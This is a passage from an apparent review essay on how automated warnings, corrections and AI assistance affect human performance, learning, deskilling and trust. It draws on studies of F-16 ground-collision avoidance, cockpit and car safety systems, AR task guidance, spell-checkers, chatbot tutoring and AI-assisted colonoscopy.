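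The Air Force brought Auto GCAS into its fleet in September 2014, according to *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* (Wright-Patterson AFB). *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported what was considered the system's fourth confirmed save. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee, possibly the same pilot, who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled up for him. These cases are strong evidence that automatic correction can work where a warning could not. They don't show whether having the system changes how conscious pilots fly.

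Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots with extensive experience of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, a manoeuvre that matched their training, and two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display that move together as an activation approaches. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the project, concluded that the system's design and testing seemed to promote well-calibrated trust.

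The arrows help the pilot anticipate the system, but they also show her how much room she has left. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could use them to fly closer to the ground, or come to treat Auto GCAS as a combat tool that will always save them. This would be the risk compensation described earlier for drivers.

Auto GCAS's designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of accidents that had happened before. If the system achieved this, pilots would have to get into such situations 50 times as often to cancel the benefit, which seems very unlikely. But the figure is based on how pilots flew without Auto GCAS. A pilot who used it as a combat tool might get into situations that are rare in the old accident records, and its success rate could be lower in those situations.

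Interviews with test pilots can't settle whether the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) changes how pilots fly. Test pilots' job is to find a system's limits, so they may be less inclined than other pilots to assume that it always works. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during a year of field study, and asked about the system's effect on their behaviour, among other things. Flight recordings from before and after the system's introduction would be a better test, because pilots may not notice gradual changes in how they fly, or may not want to admit them.

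#### Cars that warn, steer and brake

Ordinary cars use several of the same interventions. A lane-departure warning sounds or vibrates when the driver crosses a line without indicating. Lane-keeping assistance steers the car back into its lane. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver hasn't responded enough.

A warning leaves the driver with the whole task, including the part she has just failed at. If her car drifts sideways at half a metre per second and she takes a second and a half to react, it will move another 75 centimetres before she steers. That is early enough on a wide road with an empty hard shoulder, but perhaps not on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. A driver who has fallen asleep may take even longer to react.

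Lane-keeping and emergency braking both correct the driver's errors, but they probably affect her attention differently. Emergency braking, like Auto GCAS, acts late and rarely, so she can't rely on it for ordinary braking without a series of frightening stops. Lane-keeping may act many times on one journey, and its corrections are gentle enough to ignore. If she looks away and the car stays in its lane, she learns that looking away was safe. Systems that keep the car centred all the time leave her to watch a machine steer, and Mackworth's and Bainbridge's work suggests that people do this badly.

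Crash rates are the right measure for choosing between these kinds of assistance, because they include any extra risks that drivers take. But they are easy to misread. Careful buyers may choose the safer cars, which is why the Munich taxi trial assigned cars at random. Drivers can also switch some systems off. If cars with lane-departure warning crash about as often as cars without it, the warnings may be useless, which would be a reason to replace them with automatic steering. Or they may work well but annoy so many drivers that few leave them on, which would be a reason to make them less annoying.

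### Mistakes in the middle of a procedure

Someone assembling a stool or cooking from an unfamiliar recipe usually has more time than a pilot and may make many small errors that don't matter. Caetano, Aponte and Sra (2024), in *An Interaction Design Toolkit for Physical Task Guidance*, ask whether a system should step in at every mistake or weigh the harm each one does to the result against the benefit of letting the person concentrate.

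Human instructors seem to warn the person of a mistake rather than correct it or guide each step. In *HoloAssist* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), 350 pairs of people worked through 20 practical tasks, such as changing a belt, setting up a printer and assembling furniture. One person wore a headset with a camera. The other, who knew the task in detail, watched the video remotely and gave spoken guidance. The recordings total 166 hours, and annotators labelled about 6 per cent of the small individual actions as mistakes.

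Instructors interrupted critical mistakes within five seconds, such as inserting a games controller wrongly or misplacing a tray. These were mostly in tasks where one wrong step blocks the next. Instructors left other mistakes for later, or the person corrected them herself. These included dropping a screw or an Allen key during furniture assembly. Instructors also often gave further instructions before any mistake, when the person looked confused.

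Some errors, such as dropping a screw, don't need an assistant. The person can see and hear the screw fall, and the remedy is obvious, so an instructor who mentions it only interrupts them.

These observations show what instructors do, which isn't necessarily what works best. Wang and colleagues didn't compare instructors assigned to interrupt early with instructors assigned to interrupt late, and they left a detailed study of how mistakes were corrected to future work. They also tested whether software could recognise the mistakes. The model with the best overall score found about 31 per cent of them, and only one in eight of its alarms was right. With the costs used earlier, a probability of one in eight is just high enough to justify intervening if k is 0, but too low if k is 1. Models have improved since 2023, but the example shows that a modest vigilance cost can determine whether a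 weak detector should intervene.

#### RegulAR and the cost to later steps

*RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant meant to identify which mistakes matter. It runs on an augmented-reality headset, which lays text and diagrams over the wearer's view. Before the task begins, a language model turns the written instructions into a graph showing which steps depend on which. During the task, another model checks recent images from the headset every five seconds for skipped or added steps, substitutions and actions that went wrong.

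When it finds an error, RegulAR estimates the effect on the rest of the task. Each affected action gets an importance score, which is higher if many later actions depend on it and if it comes early. RegulAR multiplies this by an estimate of risk to get a value r between 0 and 1, and combines the values for all affected actions:

impact = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

If three actions have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their combined impact is 0.64. Several small problems can combine into a serious one, but the impact never exceeds 1. RegulAR makes its display more visible as the impact rises. When someone stirred eggs with a spoon, it mildly suggested that a fork or whisk would let in more air. After another mistake, putting in cocoa powder, it explained the damage and told the user to start again from cracking the eggs.

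Twelve people each made scrambled eggs and a scented candle, using RegulAR for one task and a version without the graph for the other. The researchers made errors more likely by leaving out some ingredients and supplying misleading ones, such as cocoa powder where the recipe needed pepper. On a seven-point scale, participants rated RegulAR 6.1 for helping them recognise errors, compared with 4.0 for the other version. For understanding the consequences of an error, the ratings were 6.3 and 3.9. The two versions did not differ significantly in how disruptive participants found the guidance.

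The graph reduced false alarms about skipped steps from 45 to 5. Without it, the assistant caught 12 of 18 skipped steps, and only about a fifth of its alarms were right. With the graph, RegulAR caught 16 of 21, so it still missed about a quarter. The real catch rates may be lower, because the researchers left out cases in which the system had misidentified the action.

This matters because some participants left decisions to the assistant, especially when they were unsure. Ye and colleagues don't regard this as wrong in itself, since help is most useful to people who don't know what to do. But these people are also the least able to notice when the assistant has missed something. Six of the twelve participants said the assistant was sometimes slow, and some of its advice came too late. Someone who has learned to rely on warnings may start the next step before a late one arrives.

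Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their study gives better evidence that people felt supported than that they recovered from errors more successfully. The study also didn't test whether participants noticed fewer problems themselves than they would have with a printed recipe.

#### TRAFA and feedback before the error

RegulAR reacts to errors that have already happened. *TRAFA* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to catch them about a second earlier. Participants saw the names of seven colours for one second, then had to stack seven toy blocks in that order. An overhead camera tracked their hands, and a model predicted where the hands would move during the next second. If a hand was heading for the stack and the last block it had touched was the wrong one, the system warned the participant by sound, on a screen, or both. Participants could touch and rearrange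 blocks freely, because only placing a wrong block on the stack counted as an error.

Twenty people did the task with early feedback, with feedback after each wrong placement, and with none.

| | Before the error | After the error | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with no wrong placement | 65% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Average departure from the correct sequence, in blocks | 0.74 | 2.06 | 2.70 |
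| Feedback events per trial | 2.5 | 2.3 | None |
| Correct blocks per minute | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Average time, in seconds | 46.9 | 47.1 | 33.1 |

The top row exaggerates the advantage of early feedback. A trial failed as soon as one wrong block was on the stack, even if the participant removed it at once, so later feedback could not reverse the failure. The second row is a fairer comparison. Early feedback still has a wide advantage there, and all 20 participants did better with it.

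Participants received about as many warnings when the warnings came before errors as when they came after. Since the forecasting model was rarely wrong when it predicted a placement, participants probably reached for wrong blocks about as often in both conditions. The early warnings prevented wrong placements but did not improve participants' memory of the sequence. Few people could have remembered seven colours after one second, and the visual warning showed the colour they needed next. A participant who had forgotten the order could move any block towards the stack and wait to be shown the right colour, in which case the warning served as step-by-step guidance.

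Mokhtar and colleagues observed that people became more cautious with early feedback, sometimes pausing to reconsider when warned. They may have been paying closer attention, or they may have been waiting for the system to confirm their choice. The researchers could have tested this by turning the warnings off halfway through without telling participants. Those who had become more attentive would have kept pausing and made fewer errors than people who had never received warnings, while those waiting for confirmation would have taken the silence as approval.

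The case for giving feedback before an error is strong when the action can't be undone, such as adding cocoa powder to beaten eggs. An error with toy blocks takes a few seconds to fix, and feedback afterwards lets the person see what she did wrong, which may matter for learning.

### What guidance and correction leave her able to notice

Someone who works from her own plan can find slips by comparing what happened with what she meant to do. She can still do this if the assistant warns her only after an error. If the assistant silently corrects the error, she can't find the slip this way, because the result already matches her intention by the time she looks.

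Someone who follows instructions compares what happened with what the assistant told her to do, so she can still notice that she has poured the milk into the wrong bowl, but she is less likely to notice a wrong instruction unless she knows the task well enough to do it alone. In the RegulAR study, the version without a graph lost track of what was in one participant's bowl and repeatedly suggested adding milk that was already there. The egg mixture ended up too thin, although the participant could have rejected the advice by remembering the milk already added.

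Guidance mainly protects the operator from her own mistakes, meaning wrong intentions, but exposes her to the assistant's. Correction after the event protects her from both slips and mistakes, but only those the assistant detects. Which risk is worse depends on how much she knows. An experienced cook who follows a faulty instruction gives up good judgement for bad. A beginner has little judgement to give up, and a warning that something is wrong with the mixture won't help her if she doesn't know what it is.

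Guidance can give the user more information to judge by if it shows the state of the task as well as the next step. When Ye and colleagues gave six people static instructions and an assistant that answered questions, the participants rarely asked what to do next. Instead, they asked "Is this right?" and "Can I move on?" RegulAR's graph displays the steps that the system has classified as complete, so a user who sees the milk marked as missing can compare this with what she remembers. Participants said the graph helped them understand the task, but the study didn't address whether it also helps them catch the assistant's own errors.

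The assistant can also give guidance only when the person asks for it. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe such an assistant, AskEase, in *From Struggle to Success*. It is for blind and partially sighted people who use a screen reader, software that turns what is on a computer screen into speech. AskEase examines the current screen and explains the next steps as keyboard commands. Twelve people completed more unfamiliar tasks with it than with their usual tools, and with less effort and frustration. They still did each step themselves and worked without guidance between requests.

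Chen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that guidance of this kind carries less risk of overreliance than software that does the whole task. They compared the guidance with search engines and other help that participants already used, so their study doesn't test that claim. Help on request also depends on the person realising she needs it. Someone who can't find a menu knows she is stuck, but the writer who typed "role-out" has no reason to ask.

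For errors like hers, where there is time to act and the operator knows the task, a warning is usually best because it makes her look at the sentence and leaves the decision to her. Automatic correction is easier to justify when she can't respond in time, or when the error is trivial, the correction is almost certainly right, and the change is easy to see and undo. Step-by-step guidance suits people who don't yet know the procedure. These recommendations rest mainly on the drawbacks of each intervention and on what it leaves visible. Testing them directly would require an experiment in which the same people did the same task with each intervention, and the assistant made the same errors each time.

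## What does being corrected do to a person's own skill?

A writer whose phone changes "recieve" to "receive" every time may never learn to spell the word. Her messages are correct, so neither she nor her readers can tell that she doesn't know it until she writes something by hand.

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well a person does a task now with whatever help is available, from *learning*, a lasting change in what the person can do. They measure learning by removing the help and testing the person later. An assistant can improve performance while reducing learning, and a test taken with the assistant on will show only the improvement.

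The writer needs to spell words correctly and to notice when they are wrong. In the earlier algebra, poorer spelling raises the number of errors she makes, and poorer proofreading lowers v₀, the share of her errors she would find alone. When v₀ is lower, a checker can more easily find more errors than she would, so it can come to look more valuable merely because her skills have declined.

### The guidance hypothesis

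In a typical experiment on motor learning, a person moves a lever towards a target she can't see, and the experimenter tells her how far off she was. People who hear this after every attempt improve quickly, and researchers long took that as evidence that more feedback produces more learning. In a 1984 review, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter pointed out that many of the experiments had measured accuracy only while the feedback continued. When experimenters later tested people without feedback, those who had received more of it often did no better than those who had received less, and sometimes did worse.

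They explained this with the *guidance hypothesis*. Feedback steers a person towards the right movement, which helps while it lasts. But she may come to depend on it and neglect the feel of her own movements, the only guide she will have when the feedback stops. Guidance that prevents errors during a task, like the warnings about coloured blocks, could have the same drawback.

Later experiments supported the idea. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) gave some people feedback after every attempt and others after only half of them. Both groups did about equally well in practice, but those who had received less feedback did better the next day, when neither group got any. Swinnen, Schmidt and colleagues (1990) found that people who got feedback the instant they finished a movement learned less than people who got it a few seconds later. The delay gives people time to judge their own attempt, and the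 feedback then corrects that judgment as well as the movement. A spell checker that underlines a word as soon as the writer finishes it leaves her no time to judge the spelling herself.

The hypothesis works best for tasks in which people can sense their own errors. A person can feel that she has pushed a lever too far, but someone who never learned to spell "receive" won't discover the correct spelling by waiting. Wulf and Shea argued in 2002 that findings from simple movements often don't apply to complex skills, where learners may need more feedback.

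### The assistance dilemma

Teachers face the same problem. A student who gets too much help doesn't do the thinking, and one who gets too little may be stuck for an hour or settle into a wrong method. Koedinger and Aleven (2007), who studied tutoring software, called the choice between giving and withholding help the *assistance dilemma*.

One good argument for correcting students immediately is that it saves time. Corbett and Anderson (2001) compared versions of a programming tutor and found that students who were corrected immediately finished the exercises fastest. They did about as well on later tests as students who had more control over when they got feedback. Suppose an exercise takes five minutes with immediate correction and ten with delayed correction. A student can then do twelve exercises an hour with immediate correction but only six with delayed correction, so she would have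 to learn twice as much from each of the six to make up for the lost time.

Immediate correction also stops people from practising their errors. A student who subtracts fractions by the wrong method, and hears about it only after a dozen problems, has practised that method a dozen times. *Can a ‘pedagogical’ spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?* (Blázquez-Carretero and Woore, 2021) describes an experiment by Shintani and Aubrey in which teachers corrected a point of grammar either while students were writing or afterwards. Both groups later used that grammar more accurately than students who received no corrections, but the gains from immediate correction were larger and lasted longer.

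In an experiment by Mathan and Koedinger (2005), students learning to write spreadsheet formulas learned more from a tutoring program that delayed its help than from one that corrected them at once. The delayed version let students make an error and see its effect on the spreadsheet, and helped only if they failed to fix it. These students had practised finding and repairing errors, which the other version had largely done for its users.

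These results are compatible if the best timing depends on what the learner lacks. A learner who doesn't know a rule needs to be told it right away, because a delay gives her time to practise breaking it. If she knows the rule but overlooks her own lapses, she needs a chance to find them before the assistant does. This is the earlier distinction between mistakes and slips. However, this interpretation rests on experiments on different subjects, and a proper test would vary the timing for both kinds of learner in one task.

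### A spell-checker that explains

A writer learns little from a slip, so she loses little except practice in spotting slips when an assistant silently fixes them. But when it silently fixes a mistake, her wrong belief stays in place. For people writing in a foreign language, most errors may be mistakes. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore cite an analysis of learners' German in which 80 per cent of misspellings came from not knowing the word.

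They tested a spell-checker built to correct such beliefs. When a learner of Spanish types "differente", Microsoft Word changes it to "diferente" without explaining why. Their spell-checker highlights the error, gives the right spelling, explains that no Spanish word contains "ff", and lists other words that follow the rule.

The researchers randomly assigned 107 students on a summer course in Spain to use the teaching spell-checker, Word or a plain text editor. On five consecutive days, each student typed out 17 recorded sentences containing 26 places where learners often go wrong. Word corrected half of these errors automatically and underlined the rest, offering a list of alternatives. Three days after the last session, the students typed new sentences without any checker.

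| Average errors, before and after | Teaching spell-checker | Word | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 places | 11.0 → 4.7 | 11.7 → 8.4 | 10.5 → 8.8 |
| The 13 that Word corrects automatically | 6.3 → 3.2 | 6.8 → 5.7 | 6.5 → 5.9 |
| The 13 that Word only underlines | 4.6 → 1.5 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 3.8 → 2.9 |

(The published table gives 2.8 for the teaching spell-checker and 1.5 for Word in the bottom row. The columns match the paper's own totals only if these two figures change places, so the table above exchanges them.)

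Students who used the teaching spell-checker more than halved their errors and did significantly better than students who used Word's spell-checker or none. The Word group did not do significantly better than the group with no checker. All three groups took between ten and twelve minutes per session, so the teaching checker's explanations didn't noticeably slow students down.

Blázquez-Carretero and Woore also conclude that automatic correction hinders learning, because the Word group improved significantly only on the errors that Word underlined, and they recommend that learners switch it off. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. The Word group's errors fell by 1.1 on the words that Word corrected and by 1.7 on those it only underlined, but the group without a checker also improved slightly more on the second set. Word users reduced their errors by about half an error more than that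 group on the first set and by less than one more on the second, so the two gains hardly differ. The comparison between checkers is more persuasive. On the words that Word silently corrects, users of the teaching spell-checker made about half as many errors as before, so those spellings could be learned in a week.

Nobody knows how long the gains lasted. Almost half of the students missed the final test a week later, and the weaker spellers in the group without a checker were especially likely to be absent, so the researchers couldn't use the results.

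Underlining an error, even without correcting it, can improve a person's own ability to find errors. In a study of 88 Taiwanese students by Lin and others, also described by Blázquez-Carretero and Woore, students proofread an English text with or without red lines under the misspellings. Those who had the red lines were better at finding errors in a similar text without them, and they still had an advantage a day later. But these students were proofreading someone else's text, and finding errors was their whole task. A writer finishing a report has less reason to study each red line before getting rid of it.

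### Answers on demand

A chatbot can give a person the answer before she tries the problem, so she may not make any errors to learn from. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some used a version designed as a tutor, and the rest worked as usual. The tutor gave hints but not the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

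Students with the open chatbot scored 48 per cent higher during practice than those working as usual, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had worked as usual. The tutor group did about as well as those students, though Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that it did not do significantly better.

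The tutor's result is reassuring, but it is also a warning about relying on practice scores. Its users more than doubled the usual practice score but, as far as the exam could show, learned nothing extra. Most of their improvement in practice must have come from the hints. A school that compared only practice scores would have concluded that both versions taught mathematics much better than ordinary lessons, including the version that reduced learning.

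Hints can improve learning when the alternative is practising without help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who received none. Bastani and colleagues compared their tutor with ordinary classroom practice, which is harder to beat.

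#### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for an effect within a single session. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some had a chatbot, already supplied with the answers, beside the problems. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem.

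The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension. Each took about 15 minutes.

| Share of the final three problems | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, without AI throughout | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
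| Skipped, without AI throughout | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first column is too large because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that people with the chatbot could pass without knowing any arithmetic. The exclusions removed about 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it, so more of the weakest participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers selected participants by a test that everyone took before the chatbot was available. The gap fell to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

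Some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with ability. If we leave out skipped problems, participants in the second experiment solved about 79 per cent after using AI, compared with 83 per cent without it. Giving up also didn't reduce their pay, which was the same whatever they answered. Someone who has just lost a helpful tool may be annoyed, or may not see the point of doing sums by hand. Liu and colleagues regard this loss of persistence as a finding in its own right, since people who give up sooner get less practice. They suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, and so make unaided work feel harder.

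How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had no chatbot. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. Those who had it and didn't use it solved 89 per cent, well above the 77 per cent for people who never had it, although both groups had done the problems without AI. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though their scores on the easy opening test were not significantly different. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

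Everyone in the experiments who submitted a wrong answer, including the comparison group, immediately saw the correct solution. The comparison group tried first and then saw a correction, and did better than people who could get the answer before trying. So the experiments don't show that correcting people harms them.

#### Learning on the job

Workers have less time to practise for its own sake, but they see the results of their work. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during conversations. With the suggestions, they resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the system was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement.

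The agents may have learned because each suggestion was an example of how a better agent would reply, and the customer's reaction showed whether the reply had worked. Tsipursky offers a similar explanation but calls it a hypothesis, since none of these studies varied what users had to do with the advice. The outages are also weaker evidence than a planned test.

A trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic was less encouraging. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. Doing the task with the assistant had given them little practice in it.

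### Can experienced professionals lose a skill?

Being corrected may keep students and new employees from learning a skill, and it may cause experts to lose one they already have. The most widely discussed evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

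*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and it was on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the change, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after it, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

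This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the software. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in only 15 per cent of patients under 60, compared with 36 per cent of older ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall in detection remained. But they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't rule out that busier doctors found fewer adenomas because they hurried.

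The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that detection was unlikely to have changed much with time alone, because the doctors were so experienced and the study covered only a few months. The same reasoning makes it less likely that the doctors forgot how to recognise adenomas after three months of part-time help. Their attention could have dropped that quickly, though, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software.

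van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, offer a more favourable interpretation. Doctors may be moving their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software fails. The Polish data don't show any gain elsewhere that would support this reading, but the study wasn't designed to look for one. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating.

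If the effect is real, it also changes how we should read trials of the software. On days with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, about 3 points more than on days without it but about 3 points less than the 28.4 per cent they found before the software was introduced. A trial that compared only days with and without AI would show a benefit, though the software might only be making up for part of the skill that doctors had lost by using it. That loss is the fall in v₀ described at the start of the section. However, the difference between the rate with AI and the earlier rate was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the figures don't establish that the doctors did worse with AI than before it was introduced.

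#### Later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the software and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, which was not significantly better than at the start once the researchers had allowed for differences between the doctors.

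Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but they found neither lasting gains nor lost skill. Their result is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The less experienced doctors had gained about a year and a half of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase.

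The Polish study also counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study left out the smallest, which might be the only ones a less careful doctor misses. Polish doctors had the software on some days and not others, whereas Norwegian doctors stopped using it completely and had time to get used to working without it. If the fall in detection in Poland came from lapses of attention on days without the software, a similar fall would not necessarily appear in Norway.

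Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for longer, at a single centre where half of the examination rooms had the software. Over three years and 4,712 examinations, detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who started with high rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, is favourable but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

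*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found more of the larger adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in rooms without the software. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. Patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed in ways the researchers' matching missed. Either way, the comparison concerns what doctors find while the software is on, so it doesn't contradict the finding that they kept their skill without it.

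Together, the colonoscopy studies give no firm reason to think that experts lose the ability to detect adenomas within a few months or years. They don't rule out a smaller loss of skill, or reduced attention on days when the automated assistance is unavailable.

### From ten minutes to ten years

Short experiments can assign people at random, which makes them good at identifying the kinds of help that interfere with learning. They show fairly consistently that people learn less when they can get an answer without attempting the problem. But they can't measure how much skill people will lose over years of use. If every ten minutes with a chatbot took 6 points off a score of 77 per cent, people would be unable to solve any fractions after a little over two hours, so the effect must level off or partly wear off between sessions. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know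 whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

The effect could also grow if instant answers make unaided work feel harder, because people may then ask for help more often, practise less and find unaided work harder still. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to the skill loss Bainbridge feared than anything in the short experiments, but the accountants' system did those tasks for them, while a spell-checker leaves most of the work to the writer.

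A study of long-term use would need to assign people to work with or without the assistant and test both groups without it every few months. If scores fell, the researchers could have people work unaided for a week and then retest them. A quick recovery would suggest that they had stopped paying attention or trying, while a slow one would suggest that they had lost the skill and needed regular practice to keep it. The researchers would need to compare newcomers separately with others who had trained without the assistant, because people who never acquired a skill will show no decline.

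## How well does people's trust match what the system can do?

A writer who can still spot wrong words has to decide where to look for them. Checking for every kind of error would waste the time the spell-checker saves, but she still needs to catch what it misses. Ideally, she would leave misspellings like "recieve" to the checker and reread for correctly spelled words that may be wrong in context, like "role". To do that, she has to know which errors the checker can catch and act on that knowledge.

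### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. *Reliance* is what she then does, such as skipping the second reading. Trust is based on beliefs about the assistant, and it guides reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because she has no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

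People's trust in an assistant can rest on beliefs about how well it has performed, how it works or what it is for. With a new assistant, they have no record of performance to go on. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust based on that purpose. Similarly, a writer may assume from the name "spell-checker" that it finds every wrongly spelled word, including "role" for "roll".

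*Calibration* is the match between trust and ability. Trust is called overtrust when it exceeds the assistant's ability and distrust when it falls short. Lee and See add two finer measures. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when ability changes. If an update raises a checker's catch rate from 60 to 95 per cent but the writer's estimate rises only from 75 to 80, her trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows differences between the assistant's functions, or changes in its ability from one moment to the next.

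Trust can be well calibrated overall but still have poor specificity. Suppose a checker catches 95 per cent of misspellings but only 5 per cent of real words used in the wrong place, and misspellings make up five-sixths of a writer's errors. The checker then catches 80 per cent of her errors. If she believes it catches 80 per cent of each kind, she is right about the overall rate but wrong about both kinds. She will spend too much effort looking for misspellings and too little looking for misused words.

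### Equal acceptance, unequal judgement

An operator can accept or reject advice, and the advice can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. Accepting wrong advice is *overreliance*, and rejecting right advice is *underreliance*. Suppose two writers, Anna and Beth, each get 100 suggestions from a checker, 80 of them right.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 64 | 76 |
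| Right suggestions rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 4 | 16 |
| All suggestions accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 92 |

Anna and Beth both accept 80 per cent of the checker's suggestions, which equals its reliability, so both look perfectly calibrated on that figure alone. But Anna accepts right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, as she would if she chose at random, while Beth accepts 95 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The d′ measure from vigilance research captures this difference if we count accepted right suggestions as detections and accepted wrong ones as false alarms. Anna's d′ is 0 and Beth's is about 2.5.

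Anna would have done better to accept everything, which would have given her 80 correct decisions. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad, and accepts it at a rate equal to its reliability R, decides correctly in

R² + (1 − R)²

of cases. This is lower than R whenever R is between 0.5 and 1. Matching the acceptance rate to the reliability is therefore a poor goal unless the person can also tell which advice to reject.

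Some people in experiments behave much like Anna. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 72 students steer a ship on a screen to avoid another ship. Software called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn, and the students knew it was imperfect. It recommended a turn 32 times and chose the worse direction in four, judged by a score that combined safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. The students followed 72 per cent of the right recommendations to turn and 68 per cent of the wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between them (a d′ of about 0.1). At those rates they picked the better direction at most 21 times in 32 on average, whereas following every recommendation would have given them 28.

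### How trust falls and recovers

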